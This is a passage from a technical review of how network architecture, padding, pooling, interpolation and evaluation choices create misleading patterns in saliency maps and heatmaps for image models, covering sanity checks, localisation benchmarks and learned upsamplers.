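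Some filters specialise in detecting the border. Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, compared each filter's outputs along the edges of the feature map with its outputs elsewhere. A border of zeros resembles an ordinary edge in a picture, so a general edge detector could pass this test. To rule those out, they also compared the border outputs with only the most extreme outputs from the centre. About 2% of the filters passed both tests: 81 in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet. A slightly looser threshold raised the ResNet-50 count to 193.

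When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues replaced the zero padding with reflected values, the filters they inspected no longer responded distinctively to the border. With zero padding, another filter in ResNet-50 was active along the second row from the top. Its 3 by 3 window does not reach the padding from there, so the information about the border must have come from an earlier layer. This response also disappeared with reflected padding.

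These results complicate common claims that a particular filter detects sky or road. Alsallakh and colleagues show one filter in the traffic-light detector that seems to respond mainly to the top half of the scene and another that seems to respond mainly to the street. In driving footage the sky is nearly always at the top and the road at the bottom, so an average feature map with a bright lower half could come from a filter that responds to the look of asphalt, to distance from the lower border, or to both.

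Moving the content can show whether the filter responds to asphalt or to position. If an analyst crops a scene so that the road fills the upper half, a filter that responds to asphalt should become active there, while a filter that depends on position should stay active in the lower half. Changing the padding is a second test. Without such tests, the average map shows only that the filter is most active in the lower half of driving scenes. A filter that depends on position may still matter to the network's decisions, but calling it a road detector would be a false finding.

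### The "intensity arm" in a model of mouse vision

The effects of padding can also be mistaken for a real difference between a network and a brain. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied a large network that predicts the activity of neurons in the mouse visual system from video. They ran it on moving stripes, lines and dots, sampled 2,000 units from each layer they studied, and plotted the units so that those with similar responses lay close together. They then compared the plots with similar plots of recordings from mouse neurons.

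In a late layer of the network's convolutional encoder, one branch of the plot, which the researchers call the "intensity arm", contained units that were strongly active for every stimulus and every direction of movement. The mouse retina has no such group. The mouse visual cortex has some cells with low selectivity, but they mix with the others and do not form a separate branch. The arm therefore appeared to be a major difference between how the model and the mouse encode visual input.

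The units in the arm came from the edges of the feature maps, where padding had raised their activity. When Bertram and colleagues sampled only from the central regions, the arm disappeared. A rise in activity at the start of each clip, which had been the same for all stimuli, also disappeared. The arm had blended smoothly into the more selective units because successive convolutions spread the effect of padding inwards. Bertram and colleagues found a similar arm in the border regions of a second model of mouse vision.

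They nevertheless kept these units in their main analysis, arguing that the artifacts are "part of the network's normal operation" and that leaving them out would misrepresent its internal dynamics. This reasoning is sound if the aim is to describe everything the network computes, but less persuasive for a comparison with the mouse, because a brain has no layer padding. The arm is a real difference between the two systems, but it is not evidence that training on mouse data produced a new class of unselective visual neuron.

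Two details limit what can be concluded from the arm. The sampling favoured highly active units, which may have made the arm more prominent than its share of the layer justifies. The model's final stage also reads only from central locations, so the artifacts do not reach the predictions. The researchers' broader criticism of the encoder does not depend on the arm. The encoder lacks the stimulus-specific dynamics found in the mouse, with or without the border units. Activity rises in the same way for every stimulus when these units are included, and barely changes over time when they are removed.

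### Padding the photograph

Image padding can provide similar cues, because a plain margin may affect a network much as a border of zeros does. Islam and colleagues tested this in their follow-up by placing small pictures at random locations on a black or white canvas and training a network to label the picture's pixels. Performance improved when the network had zero padding or when the canvas was black, which is zero in their encoding. Researchers also paste image patches onto canvases in interpretability experiments, usually without considering the effect of the canvas colour.

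The best-known case of a classifier relying on image padding comes from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found it in PASCAL VOC, the same photo collection as the horse pictures with source tags. Their classifier was a deep network they had adapted to the collection's 20 categories. They shrank each photograph until its longest side was 256 pixels, filled the rest of the square by repeating the pixels at the picture's edge, and cropped the result to 227 by 227 pixels.

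For a 4:3 photograph, this procedure adds 32 rows above and 32 below. A central crop then removes 14 or 15 rows from each end, but copied pixels still make up about 15% of the input. In a photograph of an aeroplane in flight, the edge pixels are usually sky, so repeating them produces smooth blue strips.

The network scored well on aeroplanes, with an average precision of 88%, and the researchers had missed the problem when they looked through heatmaps by hand. They found it by automatically grouping heatmaps with similar layouts. In one small group of aeroplane pictures, the heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom borders, where the padding was.

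To check whether the highlighted border was a flaw in the heatmap method, the researchers changed the padding and recorded the network's score for "aeroplane". They compared the original padding with five alternatives: mirroring the picture's content, cropping to a square, and filling the space with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise.

For aeroplane pictures, all three alternatives lowered the average score. Noise lowered it most, followed by a random plain colour and then sky blue, which slightly raised the score in two example pictures. With noise, the highlights on the border disappeared, but the heatmap over the photograph stayed almost the same.

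Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the test on pictures without aeroplanes. Mirroring, cropping and noise lowered the aeroplane score further, while plain padding of a suitable colour raised it. The increase was larger for landscape pictures, which have padding at the top and bottom, than for portrait pictures, which have it at the sides. They think this makes sense because aeroplane pictures often have plain upper and lower edges, since a camera pointed at the sky tends to leave out objects on the ground.

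Cropping and mirroring are the weaker tests because they also change the size of the object or add new structure. Filling the padding with plain colours or noise changes only what surrounds the photograph, so if the score changes, the padding must have caused it. This network therefore does use padding as evidence for aeroplanes, even though the cue came from preprocessing. Describing the strips as part of the photographed sky would be a false finding.

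Most of the evidence for "aeroplane" still came from the aircraft, and the researchers say that the network does not mainly depend on the border. The result is also specific to this network combined with this way of padding. Filling the square with black, for example, would give the same network a different cue.

A highlighted border can also come from the image files. *Seeing Why* (2026) describes a quantum image classifier whose evidence for "leopard" ran along the top edge of the picture. For the typical leopard picture, 89% of the net evidence lay in a two-pixel border covering 23% of the area. The leopard files had a dark top row, with an average brightness of 50, compared with 88 one row lower and about 150 in the top row of other classes. Trimming 4% from every side removed the dark frame.

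The researchers noticed the frame in their test pictures and then trimmed those same pictures, so the test set is a weaker independent check on the repair. But the training pictures had the same dark row, and before trimming, the model's maps for a typical leopard picture in that set placed 98% of the evidence in the border ring. The dark row was already in the image files, so changing the padding method would not have removed this cue.

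## Patterns in gradient maps that come from network structure

Raw gradient maps look grainy because neighbouring pixels can have very different scores, even where the photograph is smooth, as in a clear sky. Some related methods instead produce a crisp outline of the object. Network structure can produce both patterns, even in a network that has learned nothing, but readers tend to dismiss the grain and trust the outline.

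### Strided convolutions and checkerboards

The downsampling layers that cause uneven padding also leave a pattern in the gradient. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, show this with a 16 by 16 image in which every pixel is 1. A single 2 by 2 filter moves across it two pixels at a time:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The filter's 64 positions do not overlap. Each gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the outputs add up to 128. Every pixel lies in exactly one window, where one weight multiplies it, so the gradient of this total at that pixel is that weight. The gradient map therefore repeats the filter like a tile:

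$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1&\cdots\\1&-1&1&-1&\cdots\\1&1&1&1&\cdots\\1&-1&1&-1&\cdots\\\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\ddots\end{pmatrix}$$

The image is uniform, so the pattern cannot come from its content. The output is a weighted sum of pixels, so the map would be the same for every image. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights, and its gradient would be 2.

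Larger filters overlap unevenly. With a 3 by 3 filter and a step of two, a quarter of the non-border pixels fall inside four windows, half inside two, and a quarter inside one. These unequal counts also help explain the checkerboard that Alsallakh and colleagues found when they counted routes through ResNets.

*Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs* (Kinoshita and Kiya, 2020) describes the same effect in general terms. The backward pass through a strided convolution is a transposed convolution, which image generators use to enlarge feature maps and which often leaves checkerboards in their images. To prevent the pattern, the paper proposes inserting a fixed layer that sums every 2 by 2 neighbourhood before each strided convolution. In the worked example, every such neighbourhood of the tiled gradient sums to 2, so the checkerboard disappears.

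This layer also raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, from 81.2% to 86.2% for ResNet-18 and from 85.2% to 86.3% for ResNet-101. Kinoshita and Kiya attribute the gains to removing checkerboards from the gradients used in training. But the layer also reduces aliasing by smoothing the feature maps in the forward pass, so the experiment does not show which change helped.

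### Max-pooling

Max-pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each window. In the backward pass, the cell with that value receives the window's entire gradient. If a window contains 4.9, 5.0, 4.8 and 4.7, the cell with 5.0 receives all of it, although the four values are nearly equal. A tiny change in the image could move the whole gradient to a neighbouring cell. Average-pooling would instead give each cell a quarter of the gradient.

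Muzellec and colleagues measured the resulting grain by splitting maps into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad patches, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, gradient-based methods produced maps with more high-frequency power than methods that alter the input, such as occlusion.

As the gradient passed backwards through a version of ResNet-50, its high-frequency power jumped at the downsampling steps between blocks and stayed fairly stable within each block. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, so training is not needed to produce it. A network with average-pooling had much less high-frequency power in its gradient.

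The average-pooling version of ResNet-50 also replaced the strided convolutions, so this comparison cannot separate their effect from that of max-pooling. VGG16 is a more informative test because it downsamples only by pooling. It showed the same jumps, and average-pooling again removed much of the high-frequency power. Moving the max-pooling window one cell at a time instead of two also reduced the grain, while moving it four cells at a time made little further difference.

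### Filtering the gradient

If the grain comes from downsampling, removing it might improve the map. Muzellec and colleagues' method, FORGrad, deletes all gradient frequencies above a cut-off, which they choose separately for each combination of network and saliency method. On ResNet-50, most faithfulness scores rose:

| Method | Faithfulness before filtering | Faithfulness after filtering |
|---|---|---|
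| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

VarGrad, which plots how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of an image, did not benefit. The best method that alters the input scored 0.41.

These gains warrant some caution because the researchers chose each cut-off to maximise faithfulness and then judged the result by faithfulness. They chose the cut-off on 1,280 images and tested it on a different 1,280, so the filter could not simply fit the test images. But using separate images does not correct a flaw in the score. If smooth maps tend to score higher, the search will select a smooth map whether or not it is a better explanation.

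Muzellec and colleagues checked for such a bias with random maps. A smooth blob in a random place scored −0.018, and the same pixels scattered across the image scored 0.041, compared with 0.189 for an unfiltered gradient map. Smoothness alone does not produce a high score. But a random blob contains no information about the network, so this control does not test whether smoothing unfairly raises the score of a map that is already partly right. It could do so because inserting a connected region may reveal a recognisable part of the object, while inserting the same number of scattered pixels may produce an image unlike anything in the training set.

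Other measures give mixed support. A second score, which checks whether hiding random sets of pixels lowers the prediction as much as the map implies, barely changed. Muzellec and colleagues argue that this score is biased towards high frequencies, since it was 0.31 for scattered random pixels and 0.14 for random blobs. If so, it is a poor test of whether filtering helps or hurts. They also found strong evidence of improvement when pixels are inserted, with a Bayes factor of 11.3. For deletion, the factor was only 1.8, well below the 5 they treat as substantial evidence.

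A separate experiment, which did not use the faithfulness score, tested how well the gradient predicts the output's response to a small change in the image, as a gradient should. The filtered gradient did this almost as well as the full one, while gradients that were shuffled, set to zero or replaced with noise did much worse. The high frequencies therefore seem to add little information, though this does not show that a filtered map is a better explanation. The evidence that the grain comes from the architecture is stronger, because the choice of filter does not affect the results from untrained networks or the pooling comparisons.

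Filtering helped ViTs less. They have no pooling layers, and their gradients contain patch-shaped patterns instead.

### Changing the network to get a readable map

Herdt and colleagues changed the layers that produce the checkerboard instead of filtering the finished gradient. They wanted saliency maps for hidden layers, where the checkerboard can hide everything else. Their surrogate model replaces every strided convolution except the first with two ordinary convolutions separated by bilinear downsampling. They trained the replacements to reproduce the original layers' outputs and kept the rest of the network unchanged.

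The surrogate of ResNet-50 reached 76.05% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.15% for the original. The total variation of the gradient maps, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring cells, fell by an average of 12.6% across four networks. In a network that detects tumours in tissue scans, maps of an early layer now showed individual cell nuclei.

The faithfulness results were less clear. With DeepLift, a method that compares activations with those for a baseline image, the surrogates scored about 2% better for inserting pixels but nearly 12% worse for deleting them. Herdt and colleagues suggest that downsampling makes the original network depend on some pixels more than others, while the surrogate depends on them more evenly. If they are right, part of the checkerboard accurately reflects the original network's sensitivity. Smoothing it away would hide that sensitivity,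 although it would still be wrong to attribute the pattern to the photograph.

A simpler variant leaves the network's outputs unchanged and averages four slightly shifted copies of the gradient at each strided convolution. In the worked example, this gives 0.5 at every pixel. The variant reduced total variation by 19.5%, but the result is no longer the network's true gradient.

Other researchers have changed the network before training it. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) studied whether saliency maps can reveal that a medical classifier relies on the wrong cues. They removed the max-pooling layer from ResNet-18 because it produced "unusable noisy saliency maps". They also replaced the first layer's 7 by 7 filter, which moves two pixels at a time, with a 3 by 3 filter that moves one.

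All the experiments used the altered network, so the comparisons are fair, but the maps don't show what a standard ResNet-18 would produce. The cleaner maps were also an unreliable guide to performance. In a pneumonia task where the X-ray view was a misleading cue, one training method raised the test score (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap between the integrated gradients maps and the regions experts had marked fell from 0.05 to 0.02.

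### The weight-randomisation test

An edge detector uses no neural network, but its output can look much like a saliency map. This similarity led Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, to test whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They made a map for a trained network, replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers, and made the map again. They continued towards the input until they had randomised the whole network, which took 17 steps in Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change substantially as the weights are randomised.

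Raw gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, but Guided Backprop maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Guided Backprop follows the ordinary gradient calculation but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed the randomization test.

With integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks. Both methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the picture stays visible even when the gradient is random. The maps still matched the originals fairly well when the signs of the scores were ignored, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. Sundararajan and Taly, who helped develop integrated gradients, replied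 that the method passes the test if the signs are kept.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks to memorise more than 95% of a set of shuffled labels. Although these networks had learned no real relation between digits and their names, Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

### How a random filter finds edges

To explain these outlines, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter *w*, a ReLU and a final step that adds up all the outputs. Let *a* be 1 wherever the filter's response is positive, so that it passes the ReLU, and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (*i*, *j*) is

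$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

In this formula, the gradient depends only on which of the nine nearby responses are positive, and the pixel's own value does not appear. In a flat region, either all nine are positive or none are, so the gradient is the same throughout. Near an edge, some can be positive while others are not, which changes the gradient.

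A single row of pixels shows this with numbers. Suppose the values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and the row continues in the same way at both ends. An arbitrary filter multiplies each pixel by 2, its left neighbour by −1 and its right neighbour by −0.5. The response is 0.5 where the row is flat at 1, and 2.5 where it is flat at 5. It is negative only at the last 1, where 2 − 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The ReLU sets that response to zero, and the gradients become

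$$0.5,\quad 0.5,\quad 1.5,\quad -1.5,\quad 1,\quad 0.5,\quad 0.5,\quad 0.5$$

The edge stands out even though nobody trained the filter to find it. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that stacked convolutional layers may have a similar effect, but they do not prove it.

### Criticisms of the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a good method fail a sanity check. Because an MNIST image contains only a digit, a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may also respond mainly to the digit. The two maps would then look alike even if the method depended fully on the network.

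They therefore designed tasks in which trained and random networks should rely on different parts of the image. For one task, they removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. Guided Backprop then gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, even on complete digits. In another task, each image paired two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both.

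These results refute the claim that Guided Backprop is always independent of the network. However, they rest on a few examples compared by eye, and they do not show that the method is reliable for ordinary photographs of a single centred object. If trained and random networks give the same map for such a photograph, that map is poor evidence of what the trained network learned. Yona and Greenfeld accept the test's basic principle but think the test may be so easy to pass that it cannot separate good methods from bad ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that the outcome also depends on the detector.

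Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. They show that a common similarity measure, SSIM, favours noise. For matching patches of two maps, *A* and *B*, SSIM multiplies a comparison of their average values, *L*, by a comparison of their patterns:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B)=L\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

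Here var is the variance, *c* is a small constant, and cov is the covariance, which is large when the two patches rise and fall together. Random noise is not consistently related to anything, so its covariance is near zero and the product is small. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so a method that produced new noise every time would score almost perfectly.

The grain from downsampling may therefore help raw gradients pass the test. It is probably not the only reason they pass, because when Muzellec and colleagues repeated the test after filtering, the methods that had passed still did.

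Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact, and strong activations there tend to remain influential. By their formula, if every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron's positive output under random weights. Skip connections also help preserve this influence because they carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the network's class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

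The argument that surviving trained layers keep the maps unchanged applies best to partly randomised networks. It cannot explain why Guided Backprop's maps also stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer.

Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 images with blurred copies and recorded how the predictions of trained networks changed. Guided Backprop and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation found influential regions better than raw gradients, gradient-times-input or integrated gradients. A method can do well on this test and still fail the randomisation test, because an outline of the main object will often cover pixels that matter to any competent classifier. Such an outline can predict the effect of blurring without showing what a particular network has learned.

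Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient-times-input and layer-wise relevance propagation so that the outline faded as the weights became random. By Binder and colleagues' standard, this makes the maps more sensitive to the weights but does not prove that they identify the right pixels, which requires other evidence.

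Hedström et al. proposed two revised versions of the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and developed them further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random, instead of using similarity scores. They report that both make the results more reliable.

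### Recent uses of the test

Researchers still use the original test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a new type of ViT, found that its maps changed greatly, and took this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. Binder and colleagues' analysis supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) is more careful, citing the test's known shortcomings and treating it as a "complementary diagnostic tool".

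*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares both gradient maps and the calculations behind them. It describes the backward pass as a set of routes from the output to the pixels, each with a probability, and measures the distance between two sets from 0 (identical) to 1 (no routes in common). Randomising just the layer nearest the output produced a large distance, which soon levelled off near the value for a fully random network as more layers were randomised. Yet some maps kept part of their structure after full randomisation, with a rank correlation of up to 0.454 on a ViT and 0.341 on VGG16, so they only partly reflected the change in the calculation. The researchers still count this as a failure of the maps.

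The result of a randomisation test can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a ViT that produces its own explanation map. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means the maps differ at most in overall scale, so the method seemed to fail the test. But the correlation between their patch rankings was negative, and their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values can have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places.

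*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the weight randomisation test necessary but not sufficient. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) shows that maps can pass it and still respond little to the image. In its tests on pictures of pets, randomising the weights changed the maps moderately or strongly across methods, but scrambling the pixels changed most gradient-based maps only slightly.

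## Enlarging coarse heatmaps to image size

Enlarging a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map to match a 224 by 224 input adds no information about the network. The software usually fills in the new pixels by blending neighbouring cells according to a fixed rule, and that rule produces the smooth slopes and rounded outlines in the overlay.

### One active cell, enlarged three ways

Suppose the central cell of a 7 by 7 map has the value 1 and all the others are 0. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the central cell covers rows and columns 96 to 127, counting from zero. Its centre is at 111.5, between two pixels.

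Nearest-neighbour interpolation gives every pixel the value of its own cell, so each cell appears as a 32-pixel square with hard edges and the map's low resolution stays visible.

Bilinear interpolation makes the value fall off steadily with distance. If *x* and *y* are the horizontal and vertical distances from the cell's centre, measured in cells, the value is (1 − |*x*|)(1 − |*y*|) where |*x*| and |*y*| are both at most 1, and zero elsewhere. The highlight spreads over 64 by 64 pixels, four times the area of the cell. Its value is 0.5 at the middle of each cell edge and 0.25 at the corners, so the cell's boundary is no longer visible.

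Bicubic interpolation uses a smoother curve that reaches two cells in each direction. Along one axis, the weight is

$$w(x)=\begin{cases}(a+2)|x|^3-(a+3)|x|^2+1 & |x|\le 1\\ a\,(|x|-1)(|x|-2)^2 & 1<|x|<2\end{cases}$$

and the value at a pixel is the horizontal weight times the vertical one. OpenCV, a common image library, sets *a* to −0.75. The weight is then negative between one and two cells from the centre, with a minimum of −0.11 about 43 pixels away. Horikawa, Toida and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorUp*, point out the trade-off: negative weights make edges sharper but overshoot around them, while bilinear interpolation only blurs.

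| Method | Area affected, in pixels | Value at the middle of the cell's edge | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 32 × 32 | Jumps from 1 to 0 | 0 |
| Bilinear | 64 × 64 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Bicubic (*a* = −0.75) | 128 × 128 | 0.59 | −0.11 |

The negative ring can become visible when software stretches the map to fill the colour scale. If the software sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, the empty background rises from 0 to 0.10, and the whole picture takes on a faint tint. If it takes absolute values instead, the ring becomes a halo of apparent relevance.

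Bicubic interpolation can also overshoot upwards. If each cell in a 2 by 2 block has the value 1, the enlarged map reaches 1.41 where the four cells meet, even though no cell in the original map is above 1. That point is 23 pixels from the nearest cell centre. Bilinear interpolation gives a flat top at 1.

The location of a peak is therefore less precise than it looks. Away from the border, a single peak in a bilinear map can only fall at a cell centre. The positions of the centres also depend on PyTorch's *align_corners* option, which, when enabled, places the outermost cell centres on the outermost pixels and moves the centre of the second cell from pixel 47.5 to 37.2.

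### Bright patches with almost no attention

In image-change captioning, a model receives two pictures and describes what changed. If nothing changed, its attention map should ideally be blank. Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *TAB* that the usual way of drawing these maps, which includes cubic enlargement, always produced at least one peak, even for unchanged pairs. The peaks could cover patches with almost no attention.

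They reproduce the few lines of published code that resize the attention map. The code converts the map to 8-bit integers and then enlarges it with OpenCV's cubic interpolation. An 8-bit integer is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the conversion discards everything after the decimal point. Attention weights are fractions. If 49 patches shared the attention equally, each would receive about 0.02, and converting such weights directly would turn them all into zeros.

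The published maps were not blank, so an earlier step probably stretched the weights to a larger range. Stretching makes the strongest patch bright even if it received very little attention. Cubic interpolation can exaggerate the differences and spread them to neighbouring patches, but it cannot by itself turn near-zero values into a bright map.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues kept the decimals, switched to nearest-neighbour interpolation, and set weights below a threshold to zero. They tested this method on computer-generated scenes with the captioning model CLIP4IDC. For unchanged image pairs, a map counted as correct only if it was zero everywhere. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 0% to 96.21%, and accuracy at locating real changes rose from 79.98% to 84.10%.

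This comparison changed the interpolation, the number format and the threshold together, so it does not show how much the interpolation contributed. For unchanged pairs, the threshold probably mattered most. The attention formula gives every patch a weight above zero, so without a threshold, a map that keeps its decimals will fail this test regardless of how it is enlarged.

Even in the better-drawn heatmaps, the highlighted patches may not have influenced CLIP4IDC's captions at all. The captions did not change when the researchers overwrote the model's attention weights.

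### Square blocks in transformer heatmaps

Several newer transformers, including Swin, PVT and MaxViT, shrink their feature maps in stages as CNNs do, and their Grad-CAM maps often show square blocks. Swin computes attention inside local windows and shifts the windows between layers, so a reader could easily take the blocks for traces of those windows.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues examined the blocks as part of a benchmark in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026). They applied 13 saliency methods to eight networks: ResNet-50, a plain ViT and six newer designs. They used each method to explain the network's top prediction for the same 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. Two of the methods rely on a [CLS] token's attention or on rules for standard attention, so the researchers ran them only on the plain ViT. They scored the maps for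 faithfulness, localisation, stability and concentration, and recorded running time.

The blocks line up with the cells of the final feature map. Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S all end in a 7 by 7 grid, which the software enlarges by a factor of 32. PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S have no shifted windows, yet their blocks are at least as strong as Swin's. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the feature maps differently, shows the same pattern because it uses the same grid.

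PVT-v2 provides the clearest comparison, since MaxViT also has local attention blocks. Swin's design also supports the coarse-grid explanation. Its standard window is seven cells wide, so the final 7 by 7 map fits inside one window and contains no window boundaries. The researchers did not change only the grid size, which would have been a more direct test, but the evidence for this explanation is strong.

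Windows may still leave marks in other kinds of map. In pixel-level gradient maps for Swin, Nishankar and colleagues saw a finer texture that seemed to follow the windows, but they judged this only by eye.

### How large, central objects inflate localisation scores

The benchmark's standard localisation test was the Pointing Game, which counts a map as correct if its brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three networks. But the boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and randomly chosen points scored about 0.61. Most objects were also near the centre, so almost any compact, central blob would pass.

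Nishankar and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, which measures the fraction of the map's total highlighting that falls inside the object's exact outline. The outlines covered 18% of the image on average, so a random map would score 0.18.

| Network | Grad-CAM: peak inside box | Grad-CAM: share inside outline | VarGrad: share inside outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
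| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

With the exact outlines, the three perfect scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.60. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Someone who saw only the Pointing Game results could wrongly conclude that Grad-CAM finds objects almost perfectly in these models.

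Part of the drop comes from enlargement. Suppose an object exactly fills a 3 by 3 block of cells in a 7 by 7 map, which is 18% of the image. The best possible map highlights only those nine cells. After bilinear enlargement, 16% of its highlighting falls outside the object, so it scores 0.84. Real objects have irregular outlines that don't match the cells, so their highest possible scores would be lower. A score of 0.55 may therefore reflect both a poor explanation and a grid too coarse to follow the outline.

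Coarse heatmaps can still score poorly on the Pointing Game, however. EfficientViT-B2 also ends in a 7 by 7 map, but Grad-CAM scored below chance on it. The researchers attribute this to the model's linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention but which they think spreads information too evenly across the map.

Coarseness also affects the concentration score, which rewards maps that put most of their highlighting in a small area. A method that works on large cells can score well just because its smallest possible highlight is large and uniform. Nishankar and colleagues advise against using this score to rank methods with different resolutions.

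The methods' ranking on the Pointing Game varied widely between networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings. The networks also differed in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so architecture may not explain all of the variation.

### Box overlap, cropping and squashing

Box-overlap tests must first turn the heatmap into a box. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* does this by keeping the pixels at or above the map's average value, finding the largest connected region and drawing the tightest box around it.

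With this rule, the interpolation method can determine the result. If an object exactly fills the single active cell in the earlier example, nearest-neighbour enlargement gives a box 32 pixels wide and a perfect overlap of 1. Bilinear enlargement gives a box 62 pixels wide and an overlap of 0.27, well below the usual threshold of 0.5. The effect is weaker for larger objects. For an object that fills the 3 by 3 block, the bilinear box is 116 pixels wide instead of 96, and the overlap is 0.68.

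A centre crop can also make a pass impossible by hiding more than half of an object. Squashing the whole photograph into the square avoids this but lowers the horizontal resolution. In the running example, each cell of a 7 by 7 map then covers 274 by 154 pixels of the original, compared with 154 by 154 with a full-height crop.

This choice changes the paper's localisation error by only 0.6 points, but that equals the method's lead over its closest competitor trained without human-drawn boxes (36.1% against 36.7%). The change is also larger than the spread across ten training runs (36.0% to 36.3%). Because published studies prepare their test images differently, a lead of this size is weak evidence that one method locates objects better than another.

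### Sharp edges from the original image

Learned upsamplers use the original photograph to produce a sharper map than interpolation can. *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) presents one that enlarges a network's features to any size. Each output pixel is a weighted average of the coarse features. The weight of each coarse cell depends on how well the colour and texture around the pixel match a description of that cell, which combines the photograph with the network's features.

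For Grad-CAM, this has a simple consequence. Let *F* be the coarse features, *α* the weight that Grad-CAM gives to channel *k*, and *w* the weight that output pixel *p* gives to coarse cell *q*. Then

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \sum_q w_{pq}F^k_q=\sum_q w_{pq}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k F^k_q\Big)$$

The bracketed term on the right is the ordinary coarse heatmap before Grad-CAM removes its negative values. Every pixel of the sharp map is therefore an average of the same coarse scores that bilinear interpolation would use, and the upsampler changes only how those scores are distributed across the pixels.

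Suppose one cell covers half a dog and half a wall and scores 0.8, while the neighbouring cells cover only wall and score 0.2. A guided upsampler can give the dog's pixels values near 0.8 and the wall's pixels values near 0.2, so the enlarged map follows the dog's outline. But 0.8 is the score for the whole cell. It could be the same if the network had responded to a shadow on the wall beside the dog, and the enlarged map would still highlight the dog.

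The main argument for JAFAR is how it was trained. It learned to take a network's features from a shrunken image and predict the features that the same network produces from a larger version. It therefore learns how the network's features usually change at object boundaries, which is more than copying edges. But because its output is a prediction about a different input, it does not recover which pixels mattered when the network processed the original one.

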